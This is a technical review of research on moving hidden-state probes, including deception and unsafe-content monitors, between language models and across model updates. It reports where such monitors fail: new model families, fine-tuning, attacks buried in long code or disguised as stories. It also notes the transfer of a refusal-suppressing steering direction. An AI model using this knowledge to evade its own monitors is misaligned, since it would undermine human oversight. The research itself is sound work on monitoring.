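A probe's weights are of little use on an unrelated model's hidden states. Probes moved unchanged between Llama and Mistral do no better than guessing, even though the two models' hidden states have the same number of dimensions. Probes transfer much better if their inputs are the angles between each example's hidden state and those of a shared set of other examples. In tests on open models, most of these probes kept more than half of their above-chance AUROC on a new model. But some failed completely, and researchers can't reliably predict which will fail without labeled data from the new model. Both approaches require the new model's hidden states, so an outsider can't use them on a closed model without the developer's help.

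### Why the weights don't carry over

Even if two models' hidden states have the same length, they can store the same information along different axes.

Suppose model A's hidden states have only two numbers, and a probe with weights w = (1, −1) and b = 0 gives true statements positive scores. For a true statement with hidden state x = (0.87, 0.5), the score before the sigmoid is

w·x = 0.87 − 0.5 = 0.37

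Now suppose model B arranges all statements exactly as model A does, but rotated counterclockwise by 90 degrees. The rotation turns any point (p, q) into (−q, p), so the same statement has the hidden state (−0.5, 0.87) in model B. The probe's score becomes

−0.5 − 0.87 = −1.37

and the probe now labels the true statement false. The information is still there. A new probe trained on model B could learn the weights (1, 1), which are the old weights after the same rotation, and give the statement its original score of 0.37.

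Training doesn't make two models use the same axes for their hidden states. Each starts from its own random weights, and the meaning of any one number in a hidden state depends on how the later layers use it. Someone could rotate all of a model's hidden states and adjust the surrounding weights to compensate, and the model would still write the same text.

### Moving the raw weights anyway

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) tested raw transfer of probes between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which both have 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. The models answered multiple-choice trivia questions. Some probes predicted which letter the model would choose, and others predicted which letter was correct.

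Probes tested on the model they were trained on had an average AUROC of 0.966 across six models. Probes moved between Llama and Mistral averaged 0.480. Their scores on individual tasks ranged from 0.196 to 0.695, and many varied widely between repeated runs. We would expect this if a probe's weights point in a more or less arbitrary direction in the second model's hidden-state space.

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, got a slightly better result with Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, whose hidden states both have 8,192 numbers. The models reasoned about moral questions in four steps. For each step, a third model divided 100 points among five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism and virtue ethics, and the probes predicted this division. Huang and colleagues measured the error with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

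KL = Σ y × log(y / ŷ)

Here y is a theory's actual share of the points, ŷ is its predicted share, and the sum covers the five theories. A perfect prediction scores 0, and higher values are worse.

| Direction | Moved probe | New model's own probe | Equal shares for all theories | Usual shares at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 0.182 | 0.137 | 0.189 | 0.165 |
| Qwen to Llama | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.199 | 0.159 |

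The moved probes did better than a prediction of equal shares, and Huang and colleagues describe this result as partial transfer. But the probes did worse than a prediction that ignores the hidden states and gives the new model's usual shares at each step. The figures are the best from 81 layers, which favors the moved probes.

Even the small advantage over equal shares may not come from the hidden states. Besides its weights, a probe of this kind has a constant for each theory, which can reflect how common that theory is overall. If Llama and Qwen favor similar theories, the constants alone could do better than equal shares.

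Models with a common ancestor are an exception. Tsatsos (2026) found that probes trained on a base model worked unchanged on models derived from it (*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*).

### Angles instead of coordinates

A rotation changes the coordinates of every hidden state but preserves the angles between them. In the two-dimensional example, two more statements can serve as anchors, with hidden states (1, 0) and (0, 1) in model A. The angles from x to these anchors are 30 and 60 degrees. In model B, the anchors are at (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the angles from the rotated x are still 30 and 60 degrees. A probe that labels a statement true when it is closer in angle to the first anchor than to the second gives the same answer in both models.

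This list of angles is called a relative representation, which Moschella and colleagues introduced in 2023. It has one number per anchor, so it is the same length for every model.

Real models differ by more than a rotation. Suppose model B also doubled the second number of every hidden state before rotating it. The angles from x would then be about 49 and 41 degrees, and the rule would give the wrong answer. Angles let us apply a probe to another model, but the probe works only if the two models arrange the examples in similar ways.

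### How Bakker and Louizos build a portable probe

In Bakker and Louizos's terms, the source model supplies the training data and the target model receives the finished probe. Their procedure has five steps.

1. Draw anchors from the training examples, 300 for trivia and mathematics and 600 for safety, and run the same anchors through every model.
2. For each example, join the hidden states from all layers end to end into one vector g. For Llama 3.1 8B, g has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers.
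3. Calculate the angle between the example's vector and each anchor's vector.
4. Train a linear probe on the source model's angles and labels.
5. Freeze the probe, including the averages and standard deviations that standardize the angles, and apply it to the target's angles.

The angle between an example x and an anchor a is

angle(x, a) = arccos( g(x)·g(a) / (‖g(x)‖ × ‖g(a)‖) )

The target model has to process the anchors once, but its outputs don't need labels. By contrast, systems such as ACT-ViT learn a separate map for each model.

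Joining the layers avoids having to decide which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, but it doesn't give all the layers equal influence. The dot product of two joined vectors is the sum of the dot products at each layer, so layers with larger hidden states count for more, and Bakker and Louizos didn't rescale them. Probes on a single layer at the same relative depth did about as well overall, but their results depended on choosing a good depth.

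The researchers had several source models, so they also had to choose which probe to move. They tested each source model's probe on the other source models and picked the one with the best average AUROC, using no labels from the target model. They call this step calibration, although it only selects a probe and doesn't turn its scores into accurate probabilities.

### How much of the signal survives

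In the trivia tasks, the probe uses the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. The questions come from TruthfulQA, SciQ and MMLU, each in two-option and four-option versions.

In the safety task, each model replied to prompts from BeaverTails and Toxic-chat, two collections that include harmful requests. Llama Guard 3, Meta's model for recognizing unsafe content, labeled the replies, and the probes predicted those labels from the hidden states of the model that wrote each reply. In the mathematics task, the probe predicted from the first 128 tokens of a solution whether the final answer would be correct.

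The table gives AUROCs. The last column compares the moved probe with a probe trained on the target's own angles, using only the part of each AUROC above 0.5.

| Task | Target's own hidden states | Target's own angles | Moved probe | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, letter the model chooses | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 99.1% |
| Trivia, correct letter | 0.934 | 0.937 | 0.896 | 90.7% |
| Unsafe replies, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 | 81.1% |
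| Unsafe replies, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 | 89.6% |
| Correct solution, MATH | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 | 88.1% |

Replacing hidden states with angles reduces a probe's performance only slightly within one model, and improves it on mathematics. For probes moved between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, where raw weights had failed on trivia, using angles raised the average AUROC from 0.480 to 0.940.

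Bakker and Louizos summarize the results by saying that a moved probe keeps at least 85% of its above-chance AUROC. This figure is an average for each kind of task, and the two safety collections together average 85.0%. On the two-option version of TruthfulQA, the moved probes kept only 59%.

The choice of source model mattered most on BeaverTails, where selecting a probe raised the AUROC from 0.811 to 0.864. Probes trained on Mistral worked poorly on most other models there. Moving a probe from Llama 3.1 8B to Mistral gave an AUROC of 0.829, but moving one from Mistral to Llama gave 0.429, which is worse than guessing.

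The researchers also checked whether the models arrange the anchors in similar ways. With the anchors' identities hidden, they tried to match the anchors of two models using only the angles among them. They matched 20.7% correctly, compared with 0.16% for random matching. Model pairs from the same family did much better than pairs from different families, which averaged 10.3% on BeaverTails and 5.3% on Toxic-chat. This is direct evidence of shared structure, but it supports only a partial version of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, since most anchors remained unmatched.

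### Properties of the question and properties of the model

A successful transfer shows different things on different tasks. The correct answer to a trivia question is the same for every model, but whether a model's own solution is correct depends on that model. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It labels a question "unknown" for a given model if that model got all six of its attempts wrong, but its labels for TruthfulQA and Yelp are the same for every model.

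Predicting the letter a model will choose is easy, because the probe is applied at the point where the model is computing that letter. The near-perfect transfer shows that models arrange prompts by next letter in similar ways. The transfer has little value for monitoring, since the letter appears in the output a moment later.

A probe for the correct letter could rely on the same signal. A probe that detects the letter a model favors will usually be right if the model usually answers correctly, and will do badly if it doesn't. The results roughly fit this pattern. The models answered 95.8% of the two-option SciQ questions correctly, and the moved probes had an AUROC of 0.993 on that set. The corresponding figures were 87.4% and 0.962 for MMLU, and 68.8% and 0.731 for TruthfulQA. Across 36 combinations of target model and question set, the rank correlation between the target's accuracy and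 the moved probes' success was 0.976.

An experiment with three Llama models on MMLU fits this explanation in one direction, from a small model to a larger one. A probe trained on a 1B model scored 0.682 on that model but 0.948 on a 70B model. The probe can hardly have learned the answers to questions that the 1B model couldn't answer. It may have learned to detect which option a model favors, and the 70B model usually favors the right one.

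Transfer in the opposite direction is harder to explain. The 70B model's probe scored 0.505 on the 1B model, so the 1B model's own probe must have used something that the larger model's probe missed. Bakker and Louizos suggest that probes trained on larger models rely on finer distinctions that the 1B model lacks or encodes differently.

Testing the probes only on questions that the target gets wrong would help settle this. On two-option questions, a probe that detects only the target's favored letter would have an AUROC near 0, while a probe that detects the correct answer would stay above 0.5. Bakker and Louizos didn't report such a test.

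The safety labels describe each model's own reply, but Llama Guard assigned them from the text alone. An observer could therefore try to predict them without the hidden states of the model that wrote the reply. Moving a probe may still be convenient for a developer who already computes these hidden states, because it avoids running a second model.

Success on math problems comes closest to a property that only the model's own hidden states could reveal. But Ashuach and colleagues found that models tend to fail on the same problems, so a moved probe could do well by recognizing hard problems, without detecting how the current attempt is going. Researchers could test for this by measuring how well MATH's difficulty ratings alone predict success, and by testing the moved probe on problems that only one of the source and target models solved. Without such checks, the AUROC of 0.780 doesn't show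 that models share a signal that a solution is going wrong.

### Where moved probes fail

The failure on two-option TruthfulQA questions is worst for Llama 3.2 3B. A probe trained on that model's own angles worked well, but the five probes from other models averaged 0.464, and all were near chance, so choosing a better source couldn't help. The model answered only 55.8% of the questions correctly, so the letter it favored was also a poor guide to the correct answer. Excluding this model would raise the average for moved probes, before any selection of sources, from 0.725 to about 0.78, still well below the 0.891 for probes trained on the targets.

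A probe can also transfer poorly to a capable model. The researchers kept GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, out of the group they used to train and select probes. On MATH, the moved probe had an AUROC of 0.524, barely better than guessing, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B reached 0.787. The angles contained the information, but the moved probe's weights didn't fit this model. On the trivia questions, probes moved to the same model averaged 0.944 for the correct letter.

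Bakker and Louizos mention as a possible cause that GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. They ran it at medium reasoning effort, so another possibility is that its first 128 tokens were mostly preliminary reasoning, while the other models had begun to write out a solution. Running GPT-OSS at lower reasoning effort, or placing the probe later in the text, would test the second explanation.

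Safety probes also transferred unevenly to new model families.

| Target | Moved, BeaverTails | Trained on target, BeaverTails | Moved, Toxic-chat | Trained on target, Toxic-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.792 | 0.951 | 0.876 | 0.896 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.630 | 0.856 | 0.726 | 0.869 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.575 | 0.852 | 0.669 | 0.731 |

The BeaverTails results are imprecise because each test had 200 replies and only 1.0% to 4.8% of these models' replies were unsafe, or about two to ten per test. Toxic-chat has more unsafe replies, but the moved probe still lost a lot of its accuracy on Gemma.

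AUROC also understates the losses for someone who can tolerate few false alarms. At a threshold that flags 10% of safe replies, probes trained on the target's angles caught 82% of the unsafe BeaverTails replies, and moved probes caught 64%. On Toxic-chat, the figures were 66% and 53%.

Probes sometimes transfer less well when the data changes along with the model. Safety probes moved to another model had an AUROC of 0.651 when trained on BeaverTails and tested on Toxic-chat, and 0.796 when trained on Toxic-chat and tested on BeaverTails. Mathematics probes moved to another model and tested on GSM8K, a collection of simpler word problems, scored 0.705, higher than the 0.630 scored by ordinary probes that stayed on the same model but moved from MATH to GSM8K.

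Transfer also depends on the type of probe. When the researchers replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, its average AUROC on other models was only 0.577 on BeaverTails. Rescaling the angles with the target model's own anchors, which needs no labels, raised this to 0.765 but hardly affected the linear probes.

Bakker and Louizos found that how similarly two models arranged the safety anchors was a weak predictor of how well a probe transferred between them. The rank correlation between this similarity and the transferred probes' AUROC was only 0.146, with a 95% interval that included zero. On trivia, the target model's accuracy was a much better predictor, but measuring accuracy requires labels.

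### A deception probe across three small models

*Rift* applies relative representations to lying, where a portable probe would be especially useful because the text may not reveal the lie. It tests three open models from different families, Qwen2.5 1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2 1.7B, which have 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Each model answered questions about 24 facts, once honestly and once under an instruction to give a false answer as part of a fictional game. The relative representation consisted of a hidden state's cosine similarities to those of 48 neutral anchor prompts, taken from one layer about two thirds of the way through each model.

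A probe trained on one model's answers separated the other two models' lies from their honest answers with an average AUROC of 0.933. AUROC ranged from 0.87 to 0.98 across the six combinations of source and target model. The test used only 24 facts, so each figure rests on very few examples, and all six combinations use the same facts.

The prompts are a bigger problem because the instructions to lie made the deceptive prompts longer, and prompt length can affect hidden states. With filler added to the honest prompts to make the lengths equal, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 stayed at 0.87 to 0.90, but the results for pairs that included Phi-3 collapsed or reversed. The AUROC for moving a probe from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, which means that the probe ranked almost every honest answer as more deceptive than the lies.

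The filler may have caused this, because it changed Phi-3's representations much more than those of the other two models. Until someone runs a better control, the length-matched evidence for transfer between families comes from only one pair of models.

The prompts also differ in content even when their lengths match, so a probe could detect the instruction to play a fictional game without detecting a lie. *Rift* partly addresses this with a second kind of prompt, in which the model has to bluff to win a game. Probes trained on one kind of prompt and tested on the other, in a different model family, averaged 0.821, which makes it less likely that they relied on one wording. But both kinds of prompt told the model to deceive someone, and Kumar's probes reacted to such instructions even when the model answered truthfully. *Rift* doesn't test lies told without an instruction.

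### Who could use this on a closed model

The developer of a closed model can access its hidden states, so it could apply a probe trained on open models. An outside auditor could do the same if the developer agreed to return the angles. The auditor would choose the anchors, train the probe on open models and send the anchors to the developer, who would run them through the closed model once. The developer would then return a few hundred angles for each example being checked, and the auditor would apply the frozen probe to them.

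The hidden states' coordinates can't be recovered from the angles, since any rotation of the hidden states gives the same angles. But the angles do reveal something about how the model arranges examples, and a developer might object to sharing that too. The auditor could then give the developer the probe and receive only the final scores. Either way, the auditor would have to trust the developer to run the right model and report the results accurately.

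Bakker and Louizos describe a similar use, in which one party develops a monitor on an accessible model and another applies it to a different model and private data. They tested it only on open models.

Someone would still have to test the probe on the closed model, because a failure like the one on GPT-OSS would otherwise go unnoticed. Testing takes fewer labels than training a new probe. An AUROC based on 100 correct and 100 incorrect solutions has a standard error of at most about 0.04, which is small enough to distinguish 0.52 from 0.78. By comparison, the MATH probes were trained on 1,000 or 2,000 solutions.

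An outsider can use an observer to detect unsafe replies and unsupported statements without the developer's cooperation. A moved probe is more useful when the label depends on the model's internal state, as with lying. But labels are hardest to get in those cases, so a developer would have trouble checking whether the moved probe was right.

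## Do learned maps or shared ancestry make a probe reusable?

A learned map converts one model's hidden states into estimates of another's, so that a probe trained on the second model can be used on the first. In a test on 42 pairs of open models, probes transferred this way had average AUROCs of only 0.66 to 0.69 for detecting wrong answers to trivia questions. A probe is more likely to work on a later version of its own model, but even light fine-tuning lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in 45% of one study's tests. As with relative representations, an outsider can use these methods only between open models.

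### Fitting a map

Suppose someone has a probe for an old model and wants to use it on a new one. They run the same texts through both models, which gives a pair of hidden states for each text. They then look for a matrix A and a vector c that minimize

average of ‖A·h_new + c − h_old‖²

where h_new and h_old are the two models' hidden states for the same text. This is a least-squares fit, and it needs no labels. The old probe then scores the new model's hidden states with

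p = sigmoid(w·(A·h_new + c) + b)

This formula is itself a linear probe on the new model, with weights Aᵀw and constant w·c + b.

A map can correct differences that the angle-based rule can't. In the earlier two-dimensional example, doubling the second number of each hidden state before rotating it made that rule fail. The true statement at (0.87, 0.5) in model A ends up at (−1, 0.87) in model B. A map that turns any point (p, q) into (q, −p/2) moves it back to (0.87, 0.5), and the old probe again gives it a score of 0.37 before the sigmoid. Three texts are enough to find this map if their hidden states don't lie on one line.

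Real maps are much larger. Between two models with hidden states of 4,096 numbers, A has about 16.8 million entries, and an unrestricted fit would need more than 4,096 texts to determine them all. *PRISM* (2026) reduces this problem by first compressing each model's hidden states with principal component analysis. It then fits the map by ridge regression, which penalizes large entries.

A learned map is fit to predict what the old model would compute. With a perfect map, the probe would give the same score as if the text had been run through the old model, which amounts to observer probing without the second pass. An imperfect map could be more informative in some cases. If both models have a direction for confidence and the map matches the two, it could carry over the new model's confidence about a fact that the old model never learned. Comparing the moved probe's scores with those from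 running the same text through the old model would show whether this happens.

### Maps between 42 pairs of models

In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) fitted maps between seven open models with 1B to 8B parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each model can be the source or the target of a map, which gives 42 ordered pairs. They took the training data from LIMA, a collection of 1,030 varied conversations, and used only the last token's hidden states.

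Earlier methods usually match each layer with a single layer of the other model, often the one at the same relative depth. MATCHA instead estimates each layer of the old model from a weighted mixture of all the new model's layers, with weights that can change with the text. A projection shared by all layers, followed by a small neural network, then converts the mixture into the old model's coordinates. The largest weights generally fell on layers at a similar depth, but restricting each mixture to one layer made the results clearly worse.

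Sudakov and colleagues tested the maps by training linear probes to detect wrong answers on TriviaQA and applying them to other models' mapped hidden states. The table gives average AUROCs. The second column shows how often the closest real hidden state to a mapped one came from the same prompt, measured separately on held-out LIMA prompts.

| Map | Same prompt is closest | Models of similar size | New model larger | New model smaller |
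|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATCHA | 81–85% | 0.683 | 0.658 | 0.693 |
| Same relative depth | 69–76% | 0.646 | 0.654 | 0.664 |
| Optimal transport | 3–4% | 0.642 | 0.639 | 0.652 |
| Separate linear map per layer | 54–63% | 0.589 | 0.605 | 0.601 |

MATCHA beat the relative-depth map by about 0.03 to 0.04 in two of the three groups. In the third, where the new model was larger, its lead of 0.004 was within the variation between training runs.

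Better maps didn't always lead to better probe results. Optimal transport, which looks for the closest overall match between the two models' features, almost never found the right prompt. Yet probes using it scored nearly as well as those using the relative-depth map, and better than those using separate linear maps. The probes may therefore depend on something coarse that even a poor map preserves, such as how familiar the question's subject is. That would fit Ashuach and colleagues' finding that probes predict errors largely through difficulty that models share.

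The main results don't include probes trained directly on the new models, so we can't tell how much accuracy the transfer lost. Ashuach and colleagues trained probes on models' own hidden states and got higher scores on factual questions, but most of their models were larger.

Researchers have also used maps to transfer steering directions, which change a model's behavior when added to its hidden states. According to Sudakov and colleagues, Oozeer and colleagues fitted a map between a single pair of layers in 2025 and evaluated it by its effect on behavior. In one check, they replaced a model's hidden state with the mapped version and measured how much the next-word probabilities changed. Sudakov and colleagues transferred a direction that suppresses refusals, and MATCHA worked better than the other maps on three sets of harmful requests. This is stronger evidence that a map works than a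 high similarity score, but a map that preserves refusal may not preserve the difference between true and false statements.

### One network with an adapter for each model

In *Beyond Token Probes*, Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025), the team behind LOS-Net, trained ACT-ViT to detect wrong answers by several models at once, rather than to reproduce another model's hidden states. ACT-ViT treats an answer's hidden states as an image, with layers as rows, tokens as columns, and the numbers in each hidden state as color channels.

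1. Shrink the grid to 8 layers by 100 tokens, keeping the largest values in each region.
2. Multiply every hidden state by a matrix specific to the model that wrote the answer. This adapter gives all models' hidden states the same length.
3. Pass the grid to a shared vision transformer, a network designed for images, which divides it into patches and predicts whether the answer is correct.

The whole grid of layers and tokens is useful because the best position for a probe differs between models. On questions about film roles, using Mistral 7B's best layer and token on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B gave AUROCs about 0.07 below those models' own best.

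To test ACT-ViT on an unseen model, the researchers trained it on two of these models and froze the shared network. They then trained only a new adapter on the third model's labeled answers, separately for each of five datasets. ACT-ViT beat the best earlier method in 13 of the 15 cases, and its AUROC was 0.021 higher on average across all 15. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the five datasets.

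| New model | Linear probe | New adapter, frozen network | Whole ACT-ViT trained on the new model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.804 | 0.825 | 0.818 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.815 | 0.822 | 0.825 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.859 | 0.894 | 0.890 |

The last two columns differ by only 0.003 on average, so most of the advantage over linear probes seems to come from using the whole grid rather than from the other models' data. The frozen network did about as well as one trained on the new model, but its adapter had been trained on that model's labels. Repeating the test with an untrained frozen network would show how much the adapter can achieve alone.

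Sharing a network would be most valuable if it reduced the number of labels needed for a new model. With 1,000 labeled answers from Mistral on HotpotQA, ACT-ViT beat a linear probe trained on all 10,000. But the shared network had already been trained on Mistral's answers to other datasets, so we don't know how many labels we would need for an unseen model.

### Attention heads in related models

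Models with a common ancestor start from the same weights, so a probe may work on them without a learned map, as Tsatsos found. In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied whether the same attention heads remain informative, a looser kind of inheritance.

They trained a separate linear probe on each head's output at the last token of an answer to distinguish answers that fit the given context from ones that don't. A head's Truth Score is its probe's accuracy on held-out examples. They then correlated two models' scores across all heads.

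LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, which also accept images, descend from Vicuna 7B, a model fine-tuned from Llama. Within this family and a similar Qwen2.5 family, the correlations were about 0.77 to 0.98 when the models received comparable data. When Vicuna and its descendants received different data, the correlations were still 0.51 to 0.64. Between Vicuna and the unrelated Mistral 7B, they were only 0.04 to 0.08.

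Fine-tuning had also changed the attention weights very little. The average difference between Vicuna's weights and its descendants' was about 0.03, compared with 1.01 between Vicuna and Mistral.

The near-zero correlation with Mistral doesn't show that its heads work differently from Vicuna's. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect Vicuna's fifth head to match Mistral's fifth. Two unrelated models could have many similar heads in a different order and still show almost no correlation.

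Choi and colleagues tried to align the two models by looking for the rotation R that minimizes

‖W_Vicuna·R − W_Mistral‖²

where each row of W contains the probe weights for one head. With the rotated Vicuna probes, the correlation with Mistral's own scores rose from 0.10 to 0.31. They take this as a sign that the models share some of the same information in different coordinates. But they fitted R to Mistral's trained probes, which already depended on labeled data from Mistral, and those same probes produced the scores used for comparison. Some of the improvement may come from the fit itself.

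The Truth Scores can also influence what a model writes. The researchers multiplied each head's output by a gate:

gate = 1 + λ × (head's score − average score in its layer)

In LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of 500 photographs, 7.0% of the mentioned objects weren't in the picture. Gates based on Vicuna's scores reduced this to 5.4%, compared with 6.2% for gates based on LLaVA's own scores. The results on text were less convincing. Scores from Llama 2 raised Vicuna's accuracy at recognizing false answers from 38.9% to 48.5%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

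This study supports reusing the choice of attention heads within a model family. It doesn't test whether a frozen probe works on another model, because every model's scores came from newly trained probes.

### When the developer updates the model

The developer of a closed model faces this problem whenever it updates the model but keeps an old probe. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested frozen linear probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B after twelve kinds of update. The probes, which all used the last token of the prompt, were meant to detect harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and unsafe requests among safe ones with similar wording.

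Some of the updates quantized the model, which means storing its numbers at lower precision to save memory. Others used LoRA, the small trainable matrices described earlier, or QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a quantized model. Duan repeated the tests at six layers and with five probes trained on different samples, for a total of 2,520 results.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Results that fell by 0.05 or more | Results below 0.70 |
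|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

The number of independent tests is much smaller than 2,520, because Duan used only two models and a few fine-tuning runs. Duan also counted each LoRA update twice, once as separate matrices and once merged into the model's weights, with nearly identical results. But quantization and fine-tuning differed sharply in both models.

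Quantization may not always be this harmless, since changing the observer's precision hurt Rathmayr and colleagues' probes more. Checking answers against source documents may require finer distinctions than recognizing a harmful prompt does.

Losses also varied by type of probe. Across all the updates, 57% of results for personal information fell by at least 0.05, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for unsafe requests with safe lookalikes. The 8% figure may not hold for other models, since Bakker and Louizos found losses of 0.08 to 0.10 with the same kind of prompts on Qwen2.5 3B after refusal training. Probes on relative representations lost less than 0.05 in that case.

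For harmful requests, the median AUROC fell by only 0.024, but the median share of requests caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 10 percentage points.

The information usually survived the update, since new probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also repaired the old probes without labels, by fitting a map from the updated model's hidden states back to the original's. The repair succeeded in all 111 cases that needed it. Duan set a lenient threshold for success, recovering at least half the lost AUROC, but the recovery was often nearly complete. For personal information, the AUROC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of texts made the probes much worse, so the texts had to be paired correctly.

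Retraining may be just as easy in these cases. The labels describe the prompts, so they remain correct after an update. A developer that kept them can run the prompts through the new version and train a new probe. A label-free map is more useful if the labeled data is no longer available, or if the label describes what the model does. For example, an updated model may correctly answer a question it used to get wrong, which makes the old label invalid. In a smaller test, probes on the model's responses lost 0.082, compared with 0.030 for probes on prompts.

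Duan's updates also involved little training. A new version of a model may involve much more or start again from random weights, and results from maps between unrelated models suggest that a probe would then be much harder to reuse.

### Probes inside Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed model, which they could do because they work at Google DeepMind. The probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and the findings informed probes that Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini.

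Their main experiments changed the input and kept the model fixed, so they don't show whether a probe would still work after Gemini is updated. The hardest change was to prompt length. The researchers trained probes on short prompts, then tested them on attacks hidden in large amounts of code. A linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 99% of these attacks, because a short request hardly affects an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens.

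The selected probe divides the text into overlapping windows of ten tokens, calculates a weighted average score for each, and takes the highest. Trained without any long examples, it missed 3% of the long attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of long, ordinary coding requests. An attention probe trained directly on long prompts did slightly better overall, but training it cost 22 times as much. The selected probe missed 42% of attacks that another Gemini model had disguised as part of a story, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, when asked to judge the prompts, missed 21%.

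These probes are attractive mainly because they cost little to run. Gemini computes the hidden states anyway, and the best probes came close to the accuracy of a prompted Gemini model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the 8% of prompts with uncertain scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either method alone, although the margins of error were wide. An outsider with the same prompts could use an open observer model to look for the same kind of request, but would have to pay to run it.

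### What each method requires

| Method | Hidden states | Labels from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Learned map with an old probe | Both models', on the same texts | None |
| ACT-ViT with a new adapter | The new model's | Yes |
| Old probe on a related model | The new model's | None |
| Map to repair a probe after an update | Both versions', on the same texts | None |
| Retraining the probe | The new model's | Old ones suffice if they describe only the text |

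Sudakov and colleagues list this need for hidden states as a limitation and say that the developer of a closed model would itself have to apply their method.

A developer could fit and publish a map from an open model's hidden states to those of its own closed model. Outsiders could then estimate the closed model's hidden states for any text. But the estimates would depend only on the text, so outsiders still couldn't use them to distinguish a lie from an honest mistake in the same words.

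Outsiders could use these methods to move a probe to a newer open observer, but they will rarely need to if they still have the labeled texts and can retrain it.
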